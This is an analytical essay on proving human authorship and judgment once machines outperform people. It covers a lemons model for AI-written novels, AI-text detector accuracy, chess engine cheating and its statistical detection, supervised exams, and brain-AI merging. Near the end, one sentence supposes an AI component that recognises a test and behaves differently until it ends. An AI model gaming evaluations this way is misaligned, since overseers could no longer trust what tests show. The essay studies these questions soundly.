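In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market in which sellers know more than buyers. The owner of a used car knows whether it is reliable or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer a price between the value of a good car and that of a bad one. This is less than a good car is worth, so some owners of good cars decide not to sell. The cars still on offer are worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

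Jerome De Cooman has applied this reasoning to art. He argues that machine-made work is the lemon, however beautiful, because buyers value a human origin and can't verify it. Buyers offer less because they might be fooled, so honest artists never earn what buyers would pay for work they knew to be human, and some of those artists give up.

Suppose readers would pay $10 for a novel they knew a person had written and $6 for one they knew AI had written. The market has 80 human novels and 20 AI ones, but readers can't tell them apart, so they pay about $9.20 for any of them. Half of the human authors need at least $9.50 a copy to keep writing, so they stop. Only two thirds of the novels on sale are now by people, and the price falls to $8.67. The other 40 authors need only $7 a copy, so they continue. But if the number of AI novels later grows to 160, the price drops to $6.80 and the remaining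 human authors stop too.

Real markets may never collapse in this way, and De Cooman considers it unlikely for the art market. The argument also requires buyers to value human authorship, which the real-money experiments described earlier mostly failed to show. If readers pay the same for books by people and by AI, doubt about authorship doesn't reduce what honest writers earn.

The best data on books are consistent with the lemons argument but don't confirm it. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. Pangram classified more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20% of them, and none of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Even among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres.

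That is what Akerlof's reasoning would predict, but crowding alone would produce the same result. The number of books selling in a quarter grew about 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew about 9-fold, so the average book would have earned less even if every reader had known which ones AI had written. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the fall to this dilution, and they have no data on whether secrecy helped the AI books. A label can reduce doubt about who wrote a book, but it wouldn't relieve the crowding because it doesn't add readers.

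Honest sellers can escape the lemons problem with a signal that is more expensive for cheats to send. A used-car warranty is one such signal, because the seller of a lemon will have to pay for repairs. A warranty wouldn't work for a novel, because nothing happens after the sale to reveal that AI wrote it. The Guild's $10 fee costs an honest author and a cheat the same amount. Only cheats face its legal penalties, and only if they are caught.

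### How accurate AI detectors are

For text written entirely by AI, the Guild's FAQ now looks too pessimistic in saying that no "truly reliable" test for AI-generated material exists. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including stories, essays and news articles. Pangram's latest version and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt and the text, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

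One of the study's authors works for Pangram. The documents averaged 751 words, so the study's figures may not hold for whole novels. Smaller independent tests of older versions had similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

Detectors have much more trouble when people and AI share the writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of 642 academic papers. Neither flagged any of the unaltered abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote those and more recent abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The detectors also flagged 9% to 15% of the unaltered recent abstracts, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. Software built to disguise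 AI text evaded both detectors almost every time.

The error rate also depends on how mixed text is counted. Both detectors can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted as AI use, but the rate rose sharply when "mixed" counted too. The Guild's mark allows only trifling amounts of AI text, so certifying a book requires distinguishing mixed text from human text.

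A detector is also more likely to make an error on a longer book, because it divides the text into passages and classifies each one. If it wrongly flagged one human-written passage in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 10% of human-written novels with 100 passages would contain at least one flag. A scheme that required a perfect result would reject those authors. Verify My Writing's threshold of 95 leaves some room for such errors.

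### What a flag proves about a book

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations when few books are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written books and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 books, and how they change if the detector wrongly flags only one in 10,000 human-written books.

| Share of books written by AI | AI books flagged | Human books flagged | Flagged books that AI wrote | The same, with far fewer false alarms |
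|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 80 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 99% |

If AI wrote 10% of the books a detector checks, about 91% of the books it flags are AI-written. If AI wrote only 1%, slightly more than half of the flagged books were written by people, because an equally accurate detector has far more human books to misjudge for every AI book.

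AI-written books may be rare among those submitted for certification, because authors who rely on AI have less reason to apply. Suppose AI wrote 1% of the Guild's 5,000 certified titles. A scan with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 48 of those 50 books and wrongly flag about 50 others. At the false-alarm rate Desai and colleagues measured for the best detectors, it would probably wrongly flag none. The case for scanning therefore depends largely on whether that rate holds for full-length fiction.

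A flag on a book that people already suspect deserves more weight than one on a book picked at random, because the suspected book is more likely to be AI-written to begin with. Spero tested *Shy Girl* after readers had complained about it. But the readers and the software may have reacted to the same features, such as stacked adjectives and lists of three. A person who wrote that way would draw both the complaints and the flag, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

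False suspicion of AI use is harmful. In May 2026, critics accused the author of a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The author, later cleared of misconduct, went on to win the prize.

### Drafts, recordings and interviews

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at how an author produced a text, through drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation, instead of relying on a score. Drafts are the easiest of these to collect, since many novelists have years of them. A file from 2019 would be strong evidence if a publisher's email confirmed the date. Recent drafts are weaker because an AI that can write a novel can also write a rougher version of it. The maker of WritersLogic, a tool that documents the writing process, has a product to promote, but he is right to claim, in a comment on Friedman's article, that revisions are as easy to fake as the finished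 text.

Software that logs the writing as it happens is harder to fool. It can capture false starts, deletions and chapters moved and later cut. But a patient cheat could still retype an AI's text from another screen and add convincing hesitations. Video has the same weakness. De Cooman suggests that painters film themselves at work, but he accepts that footage of a novelist typing would prove nothing. Friedman also doubts that many writers would install logging software, and many would probably dislike the surveillance.

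Interviews are better evidence that someone knows a book well than that they wrote it. An interviewer could ask why a character leaves in chapter nine or what the author cut, and someone who spent three years writing the book should have a lot to say. But a cheat can study the text beforehand, and an honest author may be nervous or have forgotten.

Comparing a manuscript with an author's earlier work avoids some of these problems, but it favours well-known authors. A first-time novelist has no earlier books to compare. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of all 15 stories by hugely popular authors. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not identify the writer of any of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. An AI model can also imitate an established style.

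Together, these checks could make cheating laborious, which would deter anyone who uses AI to save time. None of them works well against a person who writes up an AI's plot in their own words, since that person would have real drafts, a real recording and plenty to say in an interview. Detectors may eventually help with such cases. When Desai and colleagues gave models a small set of stories that people had written from AI-generated ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI's in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

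### The Guild's case for trusting authors

Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, defended self-declaration in a reply to Friedman, arguing that most authors are honest and that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a logo they don't need. The Guild compares its licence to an ordinary book contract, in which the author promises that the work is original. Publishers don't verify that promise before signing but rely on the law if an author breaks it, and nobody dismisses their contracts as an honour system. Rasenberger would prefer labels on AI-generated books, but Congress hasn't required them, and Amazon asks authors to disclose AI use but doesn't publish the answers.

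Friedman replies that certification without independent verification isn't meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't candid about their AI use or who sincerely believe it doesn't count. Writer Beware calls unverified labels deceptive because readers will assume that somebody checked the claim.

The comparison with contracts is partly apt, but a contract mainly determines who pays after a problem is discovered. Hachette requires its authors to disclose AI use, but readers and reporters were the ones who publicly raised the alarm about *Shy Girl*. The deterrent therefore depends on how often the Guild would catch a false declaration. With a penalty of $200,000, a 1% chance of exposure would cost a cheat $2,000 on average, about as much as a 10% premium brings in on 2,000 copies of a $10 e-book. At a chance of one in 10,000, the average cost would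 be $20.

Random audits could make false certifications more likely to be caught. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, scanning an 80,000-word novel costs $40. Checking a random tenth of the 5,000 certified titles would cost about $20,000, or $4 for each title on the register. If the scan caught 95% of AI-written books, each AI-written book on the register would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged in an audit. The Guild couldn't fairly punish anyone on a detection score alone, but it could ask authors whose books were flagged for drafts and an interview. Rasenberger told Friedman that the Guild might add detection one day and would probably have to raise its fees if it did.

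## Chess, where engines are far stronger and people still play

It is easier to check that a chess player works unaided than that a novelist does, because an organiser can watch a five-hour game but not three years of writing. Chess is also a useful comparison because people compete both with and without engines (programs that calculate the best move). Players in international correspondence chess have days to choose a move and may use engines, so only the quality of the moves counts. Most other competitions ban engines and test unaided skill.

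IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines have improved enormously since then. The strongest, such as Stockfish, are rated about 3,650 on computer rating lists, while Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, is rated about 2,840. By the standard formula, Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games against such an engine. But ratings predict results only within the same pool of players, and engines earn theirs by playing each other, often from openings the organisers choose. Hardly any games connect the two pools, so although engines are clearly stronger, the size of the gap is uncertain.

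### When human-engine teams stopped being better

Kasparov responded to his defeat by inventing "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. The hope was that the engine would prevent tactical mistakes while the human supplied the strategy.

A 2005 online tournament let teams use any number of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings of 1685 and 1398 were far below grandmaster level, so they evidently won by managing their computers well. The organisers called this format "freestyle chess", a name that now usually means a game with shuffled starting positions and no engines.

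*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) states that human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. The evidence from the games is less clear. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by engines alone from the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. The teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when he ranked them by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked them by the size of their errors. Some of the engines had more time per game, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the people added.

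By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little remaining benefit from adding a person to a chess engine. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone finished first, and the best human-engine team came third. Kasparov still said that year that a team with a good operator could beat the top machines. The human contribution in these faster games had probably become negligible by 2017, though one tournament isn't enough to establish the date.

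Choosing between engines was one of the last useful human jobs in centaur chess, where people play with the help of engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that people used to decide which program to trust when several disagreed, until engines became so strong that this no longer helped. Later engines worked on different principles, which made the choice matter again, but by then a program could make it. *Modeling the Centaur* paired Maia, a program that imitates human play, with the self-taught engine Leela, and trained a network to choose between them. The network chose better than a chess expert did. Combining human-style and machine-style play can therefore be valuable even if no human takes part.

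*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with an engine plays better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair plays better than either alone. People often confuse the two. Suppose that, against the same opponents, a grandmaster scores 20%, an engine 70% and the two together 68%. This is augmentation, because the pair scores 48 percentage points more than the grandmaster alone, but it isn't synergy, because the pair scores two points less than the engine alone. When the engine is much stronger, a person who changes its move is more likely to make it worse than better.

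People could still help by selecting and tuning the engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study of chess tournaments by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines were involved, while skill in configuring the engines became more important. People still participate this way, but they do so before the game, and only until software configures engines better than they do.

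### What people contribute to correspondence chess

Correspondence players have much longer to find something their engines missed. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in October 2022. The final table in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) shows that 119 of the 136 games (87.5%) were drawn. The last-placed player lost 13 of his 16 games. A commenter in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of these losses with Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player may have stopped playing for other reasons. Without his games, 116 of 120 (about 97%) were draws. Edwards tied for first with three others and won the title by a quarter of a point on a tie-break.

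Edwards insists that the best players don't let their computers choose the moves. In a 2017 game he played a bishop move that engines had rejected because it appeared to lose a knight. He had seen that a bishop sacrifice four moves later would win, and engines confirmed this only when he made them examine the position after the sacrifice. He credits the idea partly to a book he had written about that kind of sacrifice. His opponent avoided the sacrifice but still lost. Edwards's thinking affected the result, since the engine would have played a different move without him.

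He also argues that better hardware doesn't explain his title. But he attributes Russian players' poor results mainly to sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers, which partly contradicts his argument. He rejects the claim that anyone with Stockfish on a laptop could draw with the top players, and challenges those who believe it to prove it. Entering an engine with no human help in a championship would be a fair test of that claim.

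Edwards was gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article he wrote after winning the title. His best examples of human ideas came from before the newest engines, and he wrote that "everything has changed" since. One of his wins in the championship resulted from a clerical error, and strong events regularly ended without a win. He thought the main remaining hope was to manoeuvre slowly in positions with fixed pawns, where an engine may not calculate far enough ahead. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He chose another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

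The next final was even less decisive. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws by late November 2023. Another member predicted that someone might win only because an opponent miscopied the engine's move. A month later there were nine wins, because the finalist Aleksandr Dronov had died with games unfinished. In these two finals, some of the few decisive results came from a copying mistake and a death rather than from anyone's judgment about chess.

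In January, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026) brought in rules that deal with some of these problems. If a player dies, adjudicators now usually assess the unfinished games. The federation also added a world title for Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on databases of known openings. Engines can analyse the shuffled positions too, so the new title may not produce many more wins.

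The new rules confirm that every rated event must allow computers. They also forbid anyone to hold several accounts, "whether run manually and/or automatically", which suggests that officials expect software to run some accounts with little human help. A player who always copies the engine's first choice is giving passive approval, but the ICCF has no reason to object, because correspondence chess rewards good moves regardless of who found them.

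### Why people still watch weaker players

Chess that bans engines has attracted far more interest than freestyle chess, which allows them. Chess.com, the largest online platform, reported more than 200 million registered accounts by 2025, although not every account represents an active player. Freestyle tournaments offered a total of 132,000 euros in prizes from 2005 to 2008, and the 2017 event offered $20,000. The Chess.com Open, an online tournament that bans engines, has a prize fund of $250,000, according to The Indian Express' *‘Chess mafia strikes again!’ ‘Daddy pays, all perfect…’* (2026). The 2024 world championship match had a fund of $2.5 million.

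The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players, so these figures don't show that stronger engines made human chess more popular. The $2 million that Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik played for in 2000 was worth well over $3 million in 2024 dollars, so prize money for the main title has fallen in real terms. Still, the figures show that demand for human skill can survive a better machine. Most of that demand doesn't pay anyone a living, because millions play for fun and only a few win significant prizes.

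Spectators seem to want uncertainty as well as skill. The Spectator (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. Modern players make far fewer mistakes. Engines draw even more often, so organisers of engine tournaments start games from unbalanced positions.

Human players have moved towards formats that produce more mistakes. Carlsen stopped defending his classical title and, as TechSpot reports, concentrated on faster games, where errors are more common and preparation matters less. He also promoted shuffled starting positions, which make memorised engine analysis nearly useless. He won the International Chess Federation's first official world title in this format after winning one game from a completely lost position (FIDE, 2026). He could hardly have recovered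 against an engine, and the game would have been much less exciting.

Banning engines during games protects players' judgment at the board, but it doesn't make that judgment independent of machines, because players use engines to prepare. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a self-taught program, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. The grandmasters had learned the ideas from a machine but still had to recognise for themselves when one applied.

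### How organisers catch cheats

To cheat in person, a player needs a way to get the position to an engine and the move back. Sébastien Feller, a French grandmaster, was caught cheating at the 2010 Chess Olympiad with the help of an accomplice who followed the games online and texted engine moves to the team's coach. The coach signalled each move by standing behind a particular table. A broadcast delay would have disrupted this, because the accomplice would have seen each position too late. Scanners are used to find phones and transmitters on the players. Organisers of the 2022 Sinquefield Cup in St Louis introduced a 15-minute broadcast delay and stricter scanning after an accusation described below.

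Organisers can also compare a player's moves with an engine's. Suppose a model based on honest games predicts that a player of a certain rating will choose the engine's favourite move 55% of the time. Five games might contain 150 moves after the opening, so an honest player should match the engine on 82 or 83 of them. The standard deviation of that number is the square root of 150 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 6.1. A player who matches 105 moves is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. An honest player would match at least that many in about one of every 9,000 sets of five games.

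That doesn't mean the player has a one-in-9,000 chance of being innocent. When cheating is rare, many of the flagged players may be honest, as with detectors of AI-written text.

The table shows the average result for cheats who use the engine for different numbers of moves, assuming their other moves match the engine's 55% of the time.

| Engine moves per game | After 5 games | After 65 games |
|---|---|---|
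| All 30 | 11.1 standard deviations above expected | 40 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

A crude cheat is obvious almost immediately, but a strong player may need help with only one difficult decision in a game, and even 65 games would not reliably reveal that. Real tests are more sophisticated than this example. Regan's comparison of freestyle teams, for instance, also measured how bad the errors were and ignored positions in which one side was far ahead. Better measurements help, but a single move that a good player might have found anyway is still weak evidence of cheating.

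### The accusations against Hans Niemann

In September 2022 Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup and withdrew from the tournament, implying that Niemann had cheated. Two weeks later he resigned an online game against Niemann after making one move. Chess.com, which was buying Carlsen's company Play Magnus at the time, then published its own investigation.

TRT World's *Grandmaster Hans Niemann 'won't back down' after cheating allegations* reports that Chess.com concluded Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money. Chess.com called his rapid rise in face-to-face chess "statistically extraordinary" but found no evidence that he had cheated in face-to-face games, including the one against Carlsen. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was between 12 and 16 and denied the later allegations.

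Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann return to the site but stood by its report. In December 2023 a FIDE disciplinary panel fined Carlsen 10,000 euros for leaving the tournament without a valid reason but cleared him of the more serious charges. No investigation established that Niemann had cheated in a face-to-face game.

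FIDE has since punished accusations more severely. In July 2026 it suspended Kramnik, a former world champion, for at least a year. Williams (2026) reports in *Chess federation suspends Kramnik for public cheating allegations against Daniel Naroditsky* that FIDE found he had repeatedly accused several players without adequate evidence. The reigning champion, D Gukesh, also thinks the problem is exaggerated, as he said in The Indian Express' *World champion Gukesh on Vladimir Kramnik’s cheating allegations*. Penalties for reckless accusations protect honest players, who may be unable to prove that they thought of a move themselves. They could also discourage someone with a reasonable suspicion from speaking publicly, so players need a private way to report it.

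### Supervised play and online play

Cheating is much easier at home, where a player can run an engine on a second device. In The Indian Express' *Fabiano Caruana on cheating in chess*, the American grandmaster Fabiano Caruana says this must make cheating more common online, although in-person events often offer more money. He estimates that a grandmaster is caught cheating in person once every few years. In a recent case, officials linked Kirill Shevchenko to a phone hidden in a toilet during the 2024 Spanish Team Championship.

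Reliable figures for online cheating are scarce. Chess.com estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat, but it can't count cheats it doesn't detect, and it has a commercial interest in a low number. Caruana adds that platforms have usually banned offenders quietly, which makes their claims hard for others to check. A secret ban is also less shameful than a public one, so it does less to deter professionals who depend on their reputation.

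Chess.com tries to make up for the missing arbiter with Proctor, software that tracks activity on players' computers during prize events. But in March 2026 Caruana said that the system had disconnected him during a 90-player qualifier and given him no points for the round, although his internet connection was working. The Indian Express' *‘Hey Hans, chess mafia here!’* (2026) reported that Niemann made a similar complaint in April, and that Chess.com blamed his connection. An arbiter in a playing hall can look at a broken clock and restart the game, but software that detects only a lost connection has trouble distinguishing an honest player with bad internet from someone trying to avoid supervision.

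### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Banning engines from a chess tournament has almost no downside for the public. A weaker move doesn't harm anyone outside the game, and people who want to see the best moves can run an engine at home. Spectators care about the result because of who produced it and how.

Most professional judgments, unlike chess games, are valued mainly for their results. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss a serious illness in 6% of the patients who have it when they work alone, and in 4% when they use AI. Banning AI would mean 20 more missed illnesses for every 1,000 of these patients, which few patients would accept. Chess is therefore good evidence that human skill can keep its status after machines surpass it, but poor evidence that customers will pay for medical or financial advice given without AI.

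Sport, live music and craft competitions are closer to chess because the audience cares about the performance itself, but someone still has to enforce the rules. A chess federation can do this because a game has a fixed start and end, each move is recorded, and the players agree to supervision. A novelist or a consultant works for months without any of these conditions.

### Exams and interviews in supervised rooms

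Exams also ban useful tools, but for a different purpose. Examiners want a student's answers only as evidence of what the student can do, because an employer or patient may depend on that skill later. This gives institutions a practical reason to pay for supervision even if no spectator cares about the performance.

Several exam bodies have decided that remote supervision isn't good enough. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a global accounting body, announced in December 2025 that it would stop offering remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were developing faster than the safeguards. The Law School Admission Council decided that nearly all candidates for the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, would have to take it in person from August 2026. Its concerns included the theft of test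 questions, so AI isn't the only reason for the change.

Employers have made similar changes to job interviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round to check that candidates understood the fundamentals. A remote candidate can read an AI's answers from the screen, much as an online chess player can copy an engine's moves. Supervising candidates in person makes cheating harder and more likely to be caught. In the model from the first section, both effects make honest work more attractive than before relative to faking, whatever the prize.

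Supervision also excludes some honest people, because an in-person exam can be much harder to attend for candidates who live far from a test centre or have caring duties. Institutions that make exceptions for these candidates have to guard against misuse. The problem is less serious in chess, because being unable to travel to a tournament matters less than missing an exam that an accounting career may depend on.

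Whether to test people without AI depends on the job. Accountants and programmers now use AI at work, so an exam without it could reject someone who would do the job well. In 2025, Meta began testing coding interviews in which candidates may use an AI assistant, which is closer to correspondence chess played with engines. These interviews show how well someone works with the tool, but may not reveal whether they could notice its mistakes. An employer that wants people to check AI output could first ask candidates to solve a problem alone, then give them an AI answer with an error in it.

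Passing the unaided part proves only that the person had the skill on that day. A chess player has to show it again in the next tournament, but an accountant who qualifies at 25 may never sit another supervised exam. If the job then consists mostly of approving correct AI answers, the skill may fade while the certificate stays valid. Airlines deal with a similar problem by regularly testing pilots in simulators, including on emergencies they may never meet in flight. Few professions that now use AI have an equivalent, and introducing one would mean paying experienced staff to practise work that a machine normally does for them.

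## Human judgment inside a merged human-AI mind

An arbiter can take away a chess player's phone, and an examiner can ban laptops, but neither could remove the AI from someone whose brain and AI system worked as a single mind. No such mind exists, and today's brain implants mainly help paralysed people control computers. But some powerful people in technology want to join human brains to AI so that people can keep up with it.

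### Proposals to merge, and the problem of speed

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, OpenAI head Sam Altman argued that people and AI should form "one team", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and counted close friendship with a chatbot as one possible form of it. The Nation (2026) criticised him for not expecting humanity to exist in its current form for long.

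Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, is more concerned with speed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he predicted that an AI communicating at terabits per second would get bored waiting for people who manage only a few bits. For the AI, he said, this would be "like talking to a tree". He hoped implants might reach a million bits per second within about five years.

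Investors have taken the idea seriously. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded to build faster brain interfaces. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company raised $252 million in seed funding. In *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, Olson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until brain interfaces can augment their intelligence.

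A faster brain-computer connection wouldn't necessarily make people decide faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals an implant can record from the choices a person can make and confirm. Jiang cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people decide what to do next at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and memorising. One bit is enough for a yes-or-no choice. More electrodes could reduce errors and save effort, but people would still need time to form the next choice. These measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so people might still be able to form plans internally at a faster rate. *Living Together* (2017) gives a higher estimate of about 100 bits per second for human communication, which is still ten million times slower than its figure for a computer.

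A competitor could therefore gain by leaving the brain out. Suppose a merged mind makes decisions one after another. Its artificial part takes a thousandth of a second for each, and consulting the biological part adds half a second. Even if it consults the biological part on only one decision in 1,000, it takes 1.5 seconds to make 1,000 decisions, while a purely artificial rival takes one second.

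*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. The model assumes that consent is valid only if the person's own brain does the thinking behind it. The brain can exchange only as much information with an implant as it can process, so the capacity for valid consent has a ceiling however powerful the implant is. AI's ability, meanwhile, grows exponentially. If the ceiling were eight times an unaided brain's capacity and AI's ability doubled every year, implants would let people keep up with AI for three years after it matched the unaided brain. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue, which raises the ceiling but may change who the person is.

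Implants also become outdated. *Enhancement and obsolescence* (2015) argues that if enhancements keep improving, each enhanced person will soon be obsolete. A company can replace its AI model overnight, but it can't operate on its employees' brains every few months to update their implants.

Musk's partial answer is that people could serve as a "source of will". He observes that the thinking part of the brain already works largely to satisfy older, simpler parts that supply desires, and suggests AI could do the same. The person wouldn't need to be fast, because a goal chosen once can guide millions of later decisions. This is a better argument for keeping the biological part than any promise of faster typing, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure, because a rival that pursues only growth doesn't need anyone to supply its goals.

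### Bostrom on outsourced minds and costly display

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this kind of competition to its extreme in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined uploads, which are human minds copied into software, rather than brains with implants. In his scenario, once engineers can isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, an upload can buy arithmetic, language or even the management of its own affairs from specialised modules. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which makes outsourcing cheaper. An upload that keeps doing everything itself eventually loses out to more efficient minds.

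Bostrom saw no guarantee that this process would end with anything like a person. Human minds may combine their particular abilities only because brains evolved that way. The most efficient arrangement might contain no human-like minds and perhaps nothing conscious, so a highly productive civilisation could have nobody in it to benefit. A merged mind could move in this direction one function at a time, handing over recall, then language, then planning. Each step would improve its performance and need not feel like giving up judgment.

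Bostrom considered one reason to hope that activities such as music, humour and dance might survive competition. They take talent and effort, so they may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake signals of ability, much like a peacock's tail, and future minds may still have to prove their quality to one another. But he doubted that such displays would survive, because advanced minds may find easier ways to prove their quality, such as passing a certified test or letting a trusted inspector examine their workings. As a remedy, he proposed global coordination to change what competition rewards.

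Bostrom restated both arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that costly displays can be merely wasteful, as when rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

Displays that take great effort would be a poor way to prove that the biological part of a merged mind still thinks. A brilliant joke, for example, shows that the whole mind is capable, whichever part thought of it. Signals that take less effort might be more useful, because an inspector who could examine a mind closely enough to make display unnecessary might also see which part did the thinking.

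### What regulators, buyers and rivals would see

A merged doctor who denies an insurance claim is still a licensed professional, so the denial carries a valid signature. Arizona law bars medical directors from relying solely on a recommendation from another source, but an insurer could argue that a doctor's implant isn't another source. In the Cigna case, Judge Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision as long as a medical director pushed the button. A court applying his reasoning to a merged doctor would need evidence of what happened inside the doctor's head.

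KunYuan, the founder of an AI start-up, calls a milder version of this problem in today's offices "human-at-the-end". AI defines the problem, selects the evidence and ranks the options before a person clicks to confirm. In a merged mind, the artificial part might also prompt the decision to confirm.

Buyers would see a human face, which may be enough for a patient who wants company, since a merged nurse can still be kind and attentive. It is worth much less to someone paying for the nurse's own judgment. The nurse might not know which part of her mind produced an answer, because a thought from the implant could feel like any other thought. She could then sincerely but falsely claim that the work was human.

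Fortune (2024) reported Musk's prediction that within a year or two someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional video gamer because of faster reactions. Rivals and spectators would see skill and might admire it without being able to tell how much of it depended on the player. Even if all these people kept rewarding apparent human judgment, the automated firms in Patel's objection could trade with one another and ignore it.

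### How much the biological part changes

Counterfactual influence can quantify the biological part's contribution. Suppose investigators replace the biological part's input with a default signal that approves whatever the artificial part proposes, then rerun 1,000 decisions. If three come out differently, the biological part's influence is 0.3%.

With so few changes, the true rate could be from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Finding no changes wouldn't prove there was no influence, because a true rate of 0.3% would produce that result about one time in 20. A low rate can also matter a great deal. At 0.3%, a mind that makes 10 million decisions a year would make 30,000 of them differently because of its biological part, and a few of those might be more important than all the rest.

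The result also depends on the default. The table gives invented results for the same mind under three different replacements.

| What replaces the biological part's input | Decisions changed per 1,000 | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 3 | How often the person overrules the artificial part |
| A prediction based on the person's past choices | 1 | How often the person does something unexpected |
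| The goals of a randomly chosen stranger | 240 | How much the result depends on whose goals the mind pursues |

The last row is the closest to Musk's idea of a source of will. Someone who approves nearly every proposal could still shape about a quarter of the results through goals that the artificial part has learned from them. But the second row shows that a good record of those goals would give almost the same results without the person's involvement, even after they died.

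### What disconnection tests and interface logs could show

A person taking an exam without a computer is still complete, but disconnecting a merged mind might leave two damaged parts. A brain that has relied on an implant for 20 years may have lost abilities because of it, so it could perform badly alone even if it contributed a lot to the whole. An artificial part tuned to one brain could fail merely because an expected signal is missing, which would make the brain look more important than it was. Disconnection might also be unsafe.

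Replacing the brain's input, as in the worked example, avoids some of these problems and could show whether the result depended on the biological part in the cases tested. It would miss any thinking that both parts did independently, because removing either part would leave the answer unchanged. An artificial part that could recognise a test might also give the brain more influence until the test ended.

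Interface logs are most useful for ruling out human thought. If the artificial part acts two milliseconds after a question arrives, the brain can't have considered that question, since even a simple human reaction takes roughly 200 milliseconds. A brain signal that arrives in time proves much less. Jiang points out that a decoder may pick up words someone is silently reading, imagining or suppressing, as well as words they intend to say. The person has to select and confirm a decoded signal before it counts as their own expression.

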